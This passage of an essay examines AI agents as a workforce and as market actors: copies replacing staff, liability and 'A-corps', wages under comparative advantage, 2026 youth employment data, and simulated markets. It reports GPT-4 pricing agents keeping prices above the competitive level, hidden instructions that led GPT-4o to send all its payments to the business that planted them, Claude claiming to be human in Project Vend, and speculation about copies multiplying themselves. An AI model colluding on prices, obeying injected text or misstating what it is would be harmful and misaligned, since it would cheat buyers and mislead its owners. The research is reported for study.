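Communication also limits companies. Hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster, and information gets lost between them. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post that describes companies as AI built out of people, concedes that they pass information well down a hierarchy but badly up it. An employee can often see a better strategy than the one the company is following. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* points out that economics doesn't predict that companies always find the best way to do whatever they're paid for. If they did, a customer could get the best nuclear plant anyone could imagine just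 by writing a good enough contract.

A company's human members also restrain it. Tobacco companies did enormous harm, but their directors and staff would have balked at a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. An executive who orders a crime may go to prison, while most of the gains go to other people. Staff can refuse an order or report it to the police. Each company also faces rivals, governments and customers who think as fast as its own people do. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to escape these limits, because it could improve itself, run copies that cooperate perfectly and act before anyone could respond.

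He therefore rejects the inference that AI will be no more dangerous than companies are, and the claim that companies are the real threat, unless someone shows that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. He is right on both points, because much of what makes companies tolerable comes from the people in them. But he compares companies with a single mind that has all these advantages, and advanced AI may not take that form.

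### When the members are AI agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. One thinks much faster than people, another, the collective kind, combines many minds, and the third thinks better. An article on AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, says that companies come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any existing group. One reader of the article replied that clever enough organisation might let many human-level minds imitate a greater one. Nobody has shown this with people, and Kasparov's victory is weak evidence against it.

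But the reply points to a gap in Yudkowsky's comparison, because AI systems increasingly work in groups. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" AI agent is often already several models or copies working together. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 subagents on one task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a crude organisation. Anyone trying to predict how such a group will behave should ask what they would ask about a company, such as who sees which information and whose decision counts.

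The comparison with companies may hold for how a group of AI agents reaches decisions. But the restraints that work on companies may not work on such a group, because its members aren't people.

### From 1,000 people to 1,000 copies

Imagine a firm of 1,000 people who check bridge designs. The owner replaces them all with 1,000 copies of one AI model, each as good at the work as the average employee was.

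A firm staffed by people needs months to recruit an engineer. A firm staffed by AI can start another copy whenever it can pay for the compute, and stop it when the work runs out. In an interview on Podchaser's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky said that this alone could justify extreme concern about AI, even if no system ever became smarter than the most capable people. Copies could find ways to run more copies, and there would soon be a great many of them. The owner also gives up a thousand separate choices about whom to trust and makes one choice of model instead.

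Suppose each checker misses a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. If three people check a design independently, all three will miss the fault only 0.1% of the time. If three copies of an AI always miss the same faults, the rate stays at 10%, because the second and third copies add nothing. The rate for real copies will usually fall between these figures, because they may see different documents and their answers are somewhat random.

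The same problem affects new ideas. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' ideas, the expected score of the best one becomes 50 + 10 × √(1 − ρ) × e(n). With an illustrative ρ of 0.75, 1,000 copies reach about 66, no better than 12 independent people. Colleagues who went to the same universities also think alike, so the earlier figure of 82 was too high for a real firm.

Suppose a manager orders 50 employees to hide a fault, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the staff are instead 50 copies of one AI model that all decide the same way, the chance is 2%. But similarity can also protect the public. If training has made the model reliably refuse such orders, the manager can't find a more obliging copy. The firm's honesty then depends on one training process instead of the separate judgments of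 many employees.

Copies of a model won't always make the same decision, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack. It is also unclear whom a copy would be loyal to, if it has lasting aims. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all the copies shared the same aims, ending one conversation would barely hinder them, since the other copies could carry on. If each copy had the aims of its own task, its pursuit of them would end with the conversation.

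A question that goes up through five levels of management and back down takes ten steps. That is two working weeks if each step takes a person a day, but ten minutes if each takes an AI copy a minute. Regulators can control companies partly because companies are slow, and regulators would still work at human speed. The owner could insist on approving each design, but would then lose much of the speed, as Gwern's calculation about human overseers implies.

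### Whom people blame

If the copies hid a fault and a bridge fell, people would want to know who was to blame. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how people judge a person, a company and an AI that do the same thing. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 513 who paid attention and didn't rush.

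Each participant read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. There were 12 versions, with about 43 readers each.

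Participants rated wrongness and blame on scales from 1 to 7. Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no detectable difference to wrongness ratings on average. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. The company received about as much blame as the employee, and the robot received less than either when people fell ill. A robot that knew about the pollution also received less blame when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, but this difference only just reached statistical significance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Stuart and Kneer's favoured explanation is that once there are victims, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible.

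Participants were also about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say the employee did, even when they could choose the more cautious "had information". So the comparison between people, companies and AI comes naturally to them, at least in a short story, though that doesn't show it is correct. The study came out before ChatGPT, and participants may have pictured a robot from science fiction.

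### A corporate form for AI agents

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Arbel and colleagues want to use this legal form to identify AI agents. In their example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' AI systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one decided to use that network.

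Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm. They illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame whenever Betty does wrong, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, a court has to punish both.

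The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Its legal acts, such as signing a contract or selling assets, would have no effect without a digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. Every certificate could be traced to an owner, which would provide thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. AI systems need money and compute for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so its manager would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would each act as a single agent and would mostly obey the law, because paying damages would reduce their resources.

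The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, opposes legal personality for AI at present. A company consists of people, and investigators can trace its decisions to them, whereas even an AI system's makers may not understand its actions. He fears that people would hide behind "synthetic fronts". If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, even though the car owns nothing. People already abuse ordinary companies this way, and Kuipers mentions dummy corporations that shield whoever is really acting.

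The A-corp partly meets this objection, since it must have identifiable owners and can hold assets of its own. Chesterman would allow corporate structures for AI systems if any limits on liability were transparent. But identifying the owner doesn't show how a decision was made. If an ordinary company's bridge collapses, a court can question the engineer who raised a doubt and the manager who overruled her. In an A-corp, the last human decision may have been the owner's choice to hand over the certificate. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so an owner who understood little of what the AI systems were doing might have a good defence. The compulsory financial security that Chesterman calls for, such as insurance, would do more for the victims.

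List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if its makers had built it to respond to moral reasons, or if someone had agreed beforehand to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that the moral requirement is too demanding, given the technical difficulties, and that regulators have other ways to check an AI system's quality. An agreement on liability seems much easier to arrange, and it doesn't require a court to decide what an AI system wanted.

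Thick identity is the more doubtful half of the A-corp proposal. It needs AI systems with lasting goals that money and compute would help them achieve, and the experiments with promised pay showed no sign of such goals in current models. If the proposal worked, competition would favour the A-corps that were best at acquiring and protecting resources, which is how Kuipers thinks companies developed their drive to survive. Arbel and colleagues recognise that researchers usually treat this tendency in AI as a danger, but they think it would give the law a way to influence AI systems. The law would keep that influence only while courts could still seize an A-corp's assets.

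## Workers and horses: what comparative advantage says about wages

If an employer replaced 1,000 bridge checkers with copies of one AI model, the checkers would have to find other work. Some prominent economists expect such workers to find it, even if AI becomes better than people at every job. They rely on David Ricardo's 1817 argument about trade, which applies to any two producers, including a person and a machine. Sceptics often reply that horses worked alongside new machines for generations and then lost nearly all their jobs.

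### Why the worse producer still has work

Suppose an AI running on one unit of compute can write 100 programs or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one program or teach one lesson. The AI is better at both, so it has an absolute advantage in both. But to teach one lesson, the AI gives up writing 10 programs, while the person gives up writing only one. Because the person gives up less, the person has a comparative advantage in teaching.

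Suppose also that there is one unit of compute and one person, and that people want five lessons an hour. If the AI teaches all five, it has half an hour left to write 50 programs, and the person writes one more, for a total of 51. If the person teaches one of the lessons, the AI teaches four and has time to write 60 programs. That is nine more programs with the same five lessons, so it makes sense to employ the person.

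Ricardo's argument doesn't determine what the job pays. A school won't pay a person more for a lesson than it would pay for the compute to teach it, and a lesson takes a tenth of a unit-hour. If a unit-hour costs $2, the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour. If it costs $2,000, the limit is $200. The person should teach in both cases, because the price of compute doesn't change who gives up less by teaching.

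Twenty cents would still buy 10 programs, ten times what the person could write in an hour. But people also need food and housing, and whether 20 cents covers them depends on how far AI has lowered their prices. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. About one in five people in Africa is undernourished today, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something.

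The wage limit holds only if schools can buy as much compute as they want at the going price and do not care whether a person or an AI does the teaching. Much of the disagreement about future wages is about whether these conditions will hold and what compute will cost.

### Smith's case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at everything. He imagines a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than any secretary. Marc hires a secretary anyway, because his hours are limited and he earns more by making deals. AI is similarly limited by the compute available at any moment, and the owners of that compute will use it where it earns most.

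In Smith's main example, a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor could produce $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor keeps the job.

The example works because compute is expensive. The AI appointment is worth $800 more to the patient than the human one, so she will choose the human doctor only if that saves her at least $800. If the compute costs $2,000, the doctor can charge up to $200. If it costs $900, the doctor can charge at most $100, and if it costs less than $800, the patient will choose the AI even if the doctor works for free.

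Smith argues that compute won't become very cheap, because people will want more of it as AI makes society richer, and their spending will keep raising the value of its best uses. He is right that compute will have a price as long as people have to choose between uses for it, but that price won't necessarily rise. High prices encourage companies to build more data centres, and the price will fall if supply grows faster than demand.

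Econlib, an economics website, argued in May 2026 that the supply of compute may soon run into physical limits. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but according to the article, chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are one atom wide. That figure is a ratio of lengths, so if the parts shrank that much in both length and width, density would rise almost 20,000-fold. Companies can also build more chips, and better software can do the same work with less computation, so the limit on density is weak evidence that compute will stay expensive.

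In his 2026 repost of the essay, Smith says more cautiously that good jobs for everyone are possible but not certain, and that his argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. A human body uses roughly 100 watts. If an AI could do the same work on 10 watts, the energy that keeps one worker alive could run ten AI workers, and their owners might outbid people for it. Similarly, farm businesses already use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short.

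Smith thinks chip factories are so expensive and difficult to build that energy may never be the main constraint. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve, and recommends laws to stop data centres taking too much energy and land. His optimism therefore depends partly on politics, which can't be predicted from Ricardo's argument.

### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, has worked out what would happen to wages if compute kept growing. His model in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) starts from two main assumptions:

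- People develop AGI, which here means that some finite amount of compute can do every kind of work, including physical and social work. It may still be too expensive to use for some of it.
- The supply of compute grows without limit.

He also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers and compute each earn what they add to output, and that returns to scale are constant, so doubling every input doubles output. In the main model, compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

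Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes extremely valuable. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists.

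AI would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even work in which people have a comparative advantage. If people did all the farming, the number of farmers would stay fixed while everything else grew, and food would become more expensive until somebody used compute to produce it. Restrepo points out that Ricardo never showed that both sides must specialise completely. When one side is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set the prices. In the teaching example, the AI taught four of the five lessons, so a lesson was worth exactly the 10 programs that the AI gave up to teach it.

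If all work is bottleneck work, total output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + c₁H₁ + c₂H₂ + …)

Here Q is the amount of compute and A is the output each unit produces. H₁ is the number of people with the first kind of skill, and c₁ is the compute needed to replace one of them in whichever of their tasks takes the most compute. Each of these people earns A × c₁. For the person in the teaching example, c is 0.1, because teaching takes a tenth of a unit and programming only a hundredth. People who do supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than A × c, because firms would otherwise use compute.

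Wages therefore stop rising with output. Suppose 1,000 workers each do work that would take 0.1 units of compute, so their combined work is worth 100 units. If the economy also has 100 units of compute, workers receive half of all income and the owners of the compute receive the other half. With 900 units of compute, the workers' share falls to 10%, and with 9,900 it falls to 1%, although each worker still earns the same wage.

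The fall could take a long time to begin. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, compute would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match 8 billion brains. Much less growth would be enough if AI could do a person's work with less computation than a brain uses.

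A more hopeful result is that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which can't happen because a competitive market already produces as much as possible.

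This result applies only to the total, so some workers can still lose a great deal. It also weakens when land or energy is scarce, because the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for these resources. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to expand their supply. Smith worries that people could lose this competition to data centres.

How wages change along the way depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If compute is plentiful and better algorithms arrive suddenly, pay can fall suddenly. A worker may earn a high wage for the last task that AI can't do, and that wage may then drop straight to the price of compute when AI learns the task. Smith mentions a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse in a similar way at the end.

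Most of these conclusions follow closely from the assumptions, so the main question is whether compute could replace every kind of work. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as the world's best therapists were always available. Perhaps few would, because people see a therapist to get better. But people watch a football match to see other people play, which compute can't supply. Pay for this kind of work could keep rising with incomes.

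### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966. In 1910, after decades of rapid technological progress, horses were still essential to American farming, transport and war. By 1960, the US horse population had fallen about 85% from its peak.

The history of horses up to about 1900 supports the optimists. Demand for horses held up after canals were built, even though a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road and some people expected canals to put horses out of work. Canals made transport cheaper, so people shipped far more. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach business. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled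 between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly everything a horse did, though this took decades. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode describe the first petrol tractors as enormous machines that could plough but couldn't work among growing crops. A tractor that could do both arrived in 1924, and rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

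Comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 tons one mile, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 tons one mile. In the time it takes each to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 tons that distance and the tractor 10, so the horse should plough. This frees the tractor to haul 10 more tons a day. But if that extra haulage earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

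The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that didn't save the horses either. Horses also needed stables, veterinary care and a lot of the farmer's time. Smith thinks the important costs were urban land and human labour, which people could use more profitably elsewhere once they had motor vehicles.

Leontief's warning about people has not come true. He repeated it in 1982, when US unemployment passed 10%, but unemployment has generally been far lower since. According to Smith, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. People moved to new work when machines took over old tasks, as horses had done in the railway age. This record is a good reason to doubt claims that the latest machine will end human work, but a weaker reason to expect work to survive AGI, because an observer in 1900 could have pointed to an equally good record for horses.

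### Are people different from horses?

The comparison with horses is about whether work will pay enough to live on. The fall in the horse population is a poor guide to how many people there will be, because owners decided how many horses to keep. Optimists give several reasons to think people will do better than horses did.

Unlike horses, people can use new technology. A farmer could learn to drive the tractor that replaced the horse, and so became more productive. People might supervise AI systems in the same way. But a tractor needed a driver, and AGI by definition would not need one. Even if tools keep making people more productive, full automation may improve faster. If people's productivity grew 2% a year and that of automated systems grew 10%, then after 30 years people would be about 1.8 times as productive as at the start, and automated systems about 17 times. Investors would then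 have little reason to buy equipment for people.

Some optimists add that AI and people won't be perfect substitutes. An AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, which would leave economics to people while compute was scarce. But an employer who can get two economists' work for less than one economist's salary will still choose the AI. Companies could also keep adding copies of a model until AI was cheap enough to use even for the work it did least well.

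Unlike horses, people can also own capital, so someone with shares in data centres could live well without a wage. People's work may still lose its value, though, and those who own no shares would have no such income to replace their wages. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. People, unlike horses, can vote for such policies, but they would need to keep their political power in an economy that no longer needed their work.

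The preference for human services seems to be the best reason for optimism. Sceptics answer that people still like horse racing and pony rides, which employ far fewer horses than farming did. Unlike horses, though, people are also customers, and they can spend what they gain from AI on one another's performances, teaching and company. How much work this would support is unknown. Smith imagines rich people paying $300 for a haircut, but if a robot charges $3, only customers who want a human barber will pay a person $300.

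### Byrnes on what economics teaches

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks studying economics makes people worse at reasoning about AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean a system of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that could do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company and running it for years. He says today's language models are not AGI, and he makes four claims about how economists misjudge the AGI that might come.

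Byrnes first claims that economists treat AGI as capital rather than labour, like a machine in a factory, because it isn't human, although it could learn new jobs and start businesses as workers do. A reader objected that economists already have the concept of human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge. Another quoted the economist Tyler Cowen as saying that AI is partly an increase in labour and partly in capital. Byrnes answered that he was criticising economists' instinctive reactions more than their formal models.

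Byrnes also argues that the market for AGI could never settle at a stable price. When a population grows, the extra people create new demand and find new opportunities, so the value of work needn't fall. When factories make more of a product, they learn to make it more cheaply. Byrnes thinks both effects would apply to AGI, so demand for it would keep growing while its cost kept falling, and AI systems would build more and more AI systems. One critic replied that supply and demand can balance at every moment even while both are changing, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow the growth. Byrnes agreed that growth would have some limit, but expected AI to design ways around shortages.

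Restrepo's model supports the critic on the first point, since it has a price for compute at every date. But it takes the growth of compute as given, so we can't use it to determine whether AI would speed up the production of more AI, which is the process Byrnes has in mind.

The third claim is that economists rely too much on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. A cheap new technology could transform life while adding little to GDP if regulation kept other industries expensive. A reader replied that AGI would probably change many industries, and that the change would then show up in GDP. The reader's argument is better, because a system that can do nearly any job is unlikely to affect only a few cheap products.

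Byrnes ends with the claim he considers most important, that economics teaches people to expect trade that benefits both sides, even though a stronger party sometimes does better by killing the weaker one and taking its property. All the wage calculations above assume that AI systems or their owners would rather trade.

Byrnes offers little evidence that economics courses cause these mistakes beyond several public statements by economists and his own conversations with them. An economics professor in the discussion agreed with Byrnes and said that colleagues usually assume AI will always be a tool. Another reader thought that economists, like most academics, simply doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon. Byrnes replied that he objected only to economists who never consider AGI, not to those who consider it and doubt it will come soon. Restrepo shows that an economist can take AGI as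 a starting point, although his model doesn't include AI systems with aims of their own.

### What the employment data showed in 2026

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers. It found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks a language model could most easily do or help with.

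Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from employers hiring fewer of them, rather than letting more of them go. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work.

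Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey and found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment also didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed did not change this. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes a different kind of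 job is not unemployed.

Results from other countries are mixed. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, while total employment in those occupations had grown by 1.8%. But a study by the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports both findings. Across the EU, the hiring rate for people under 30 fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025. For people aged 30 to 49 it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger proportional drop.

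*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in the occupations where AI could most easily do or assist with the work. But firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms. In Canada, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in the jobs AI could most easily replace (from 3.2% to 3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. When hiring falls across the whole economy, it is hard to tell how much of the drop AI caused.

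Employers' accounts suggest that AI has caused few job cuts so far. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among those using AI, 39% had added staff in the previous year and 11% had cut staff. Only 9% of the employers that made cuts said AI was the main reason, which is about 1% of all the employers using it. Where AI contributed to cuts, employers were much more likely to say early-career workers were hardest hit than to say experienced workers were.

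Older workers may take longer to find new work after losing a job. Goldman Sachs estimated that Americans who lost jobs exposed to AI took about a month longer to find new work than other laid-off workers. The difference was about five weeks for people aged 35 or over and three weeks for younger people. According to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026), the official survey has no question about whether AI caused a job loss. Goldman inferred the cause from the occupation, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the job, so some of these people probably lost their jobs for other reasons.

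Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that base pay has changed little even where young people's employment has fallen. The price of compute could still limit wages, because a firm that finds AI cheaper than a new recruit can stop hiring without cutting anyone's pay. For some small tasks, such as those in the experiments that promised AI models money, compute is already far cheaper than a person. But most jobs also include work that AI can't yet do, and an employer who needs that work done can't use the price of compute to set the wage.

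## Markets: competition between AI agents and trade between unequal parties

Wage forecasts usually make two assumptions about markets. The first is that competition limits what sellers can charge, so a firm that finds a cheaper way to do something can't keep its prices high for long. The second is that trade makes peace more profitable than force, because a trading partner who survives will be useful again next year. People now apply both assumptions to AI agents that buy and sell for their owners, and to future systems that might own things themselves.

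Competition needs at least three conditions:

1. Sellers decide independently, so any of them can gain by undercutting the rest.
2. Buyers can find the offers and compare them.
3. New sellers can enter the market when prices are high.

Researchers have tested the first two with AI agents, mostly in simulated markets.

### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to one another. In the simulated market that the main experiments use, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, at which neither can gain by changing its own price alone, each earns about 22 per period. If both charge 1.92, each earns about 34. A firm that then cuts its price to 1.65 earns about 41, but only until its rival reacts. If the rival charges 1.47 from then on, the firm can earn no more than about 22. A firm that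 expects this retaliation will therefore keep its price high.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that simple learning programs can reach this outcome without being told to cooperate. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring, tries out prices and updates its estimates. After long training, the programs charged more than the competitive price. They responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then raising them again over several periods. Sceptics doubted that firms would use such programs, because they are slow and costly to train and easy for competitors to exploit.

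Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set each firm's price in the same kind of market. In every period, the model received the recent prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and its earlier notes, then wrote new plans and set a price. It had instructions to put long-run profit first, but no information about how customers would respond to prices or whether its rival was a machine.

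The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. One version told the model not to do anything to undermine profitability. The other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the first, sometimes above 1.92, and the firms' total profit came close to the maximum. A manager could write either sentence without intending to fix prices, so a regulator would find it hard to decide which instructions to ban.

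Part of the explanation may be that the models planned to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. It set substantially higher prices. Such plans therefore affect prices, although the models rarely mentioned price wars and other causes probably contributed.

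The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, and also when the two firms use different kinds of pricing algorithm. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where firms sold several products, the agents divided the market between them. But the main pricing experiment had only two sellers, used a formula in place of customers, and allowed no new firm to enter and undercut the two sellers.

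Human sellers also keep prices high without agreeing to. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and got into more price wars. So competition between people has depended partly on some of them misjudging the effects of a price cut. A language model could help every small shop avoid price cuts as a skilled manager would. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and these shops would have made none.

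### Why copies of one model are not independent competitors

When two competing shops rent the same pricing model, the same training process has shaped how both respond to a rival's price. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, that a developer could exploit this by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high together. Each shop would buy the agent that earned it the most, and none would need to contact a competitor.

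The chapter also describes a theoretical way for pricing programs to cooperate that human sellers don't have. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each charges 1.92 if the other's code is identical to its own and 1.47 if it isn't. An owner who changes one program to undercut the other will immediately face the low price and earn at most about 22 instead of 34, so the firms can keep the high price even if they meet only once. Nobody can read a language model's intentions from its code in this way, but a copy might still predict fairly well what another copy will do.

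Requiring competitors to use different models would not be enough to prevent high prices, since Fish and colleagues also found them between different algorithms. Using different models might help more with shared mistakes, like those of the copied bridge checkers. If 1,000 shopping agents each misjudge a product's value by about $10 in random directions, their errors mostly cancel out, and their average valuation is typically off by about 32 cents. If they are copies that all overvalue it by $10, so does their average, and sellers can raise prices to match. Hadfield and Koh mention the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

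### How AI buyers choose

AI agents could be very well-informed buyers, because asking 50 restaurants about parking takes them almost no effort. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, using a simulated market they built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 AI customers dealt with 300 AI-run businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as particular dishes and outdoor seating. An order had value only if it met every requirement, and the customer's benefit was that value minus the price.

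When the search tool gave each customer the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Longer lists also led to worse choices. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

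The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors. In a market like this, a restaurant gains more by replying quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices. The market's design may be partly responsible, since the stronger models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of a list. A marketplace could try collecting the offers and showing them all at once.

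Some businesses cheated by claiming invented awards, spreading scare stories about competitors or hiding text that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the business that hid them. Newer models may choose better. The experiment also gave agents no chance to learn from a bad purchase and go elsewhere next time, which is an important protection for human buyers.

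### A shop run by Claude

Losses are also supposed to drive bad sellers out of business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set up the shop, which lost money. Anthropic later said that employees had persuaded Claude to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that Claude had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

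For a second round, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and made other changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, although it still had legal problems and people could still manipulate it.

This improvement came about because Anthropic chose to keep the shop open and change the model, not because of bankruptcy. A shopkeeper with rent to pay would have had to stop selling below cost or close. Competition can still discipline a company that supplies or uses an AI agent, much as it does a firm that buys bad equipment, but only to the extent that the company notices its losses and knows how to fix what caused them.

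### What economic theory keeps and loses

Like Rauba and colleagues, Hadfield and Koh think part of standard theory carries over, because developers build AI agents to optimise. Some experiments have found that language models make consistent choices and bargain roughly as theory predicts, but other researchers dispute that the models have stable preferences. Even a consistent agent may pursue something its owner didn't intend, because instructions, like contracts, are incomplete.

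The main argument for leaving markets alone is weaker when AI agents buy on people's behalf. The argument is that, under ideal conditions, competition leads to an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The proof assumes that buyers choose what they want. If an AI agent misunderstands its owner, the owner can end up with the wrong goods even in a perfectly competitive market.

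Bargaining could also suffer. A stubborn negotiator often gets better terms, so people will be tempted to make their AI agents stubborn. Suppose a bicycle seller tells an agent to refuse anything below $90, and a buyer tells another to refuse anything above $80. If both people would have accepted $85, their agents have prevented a sale that would have benefited them. People who hire human negotiators face this problem too, but they have much less control over how the negotiator thinks.

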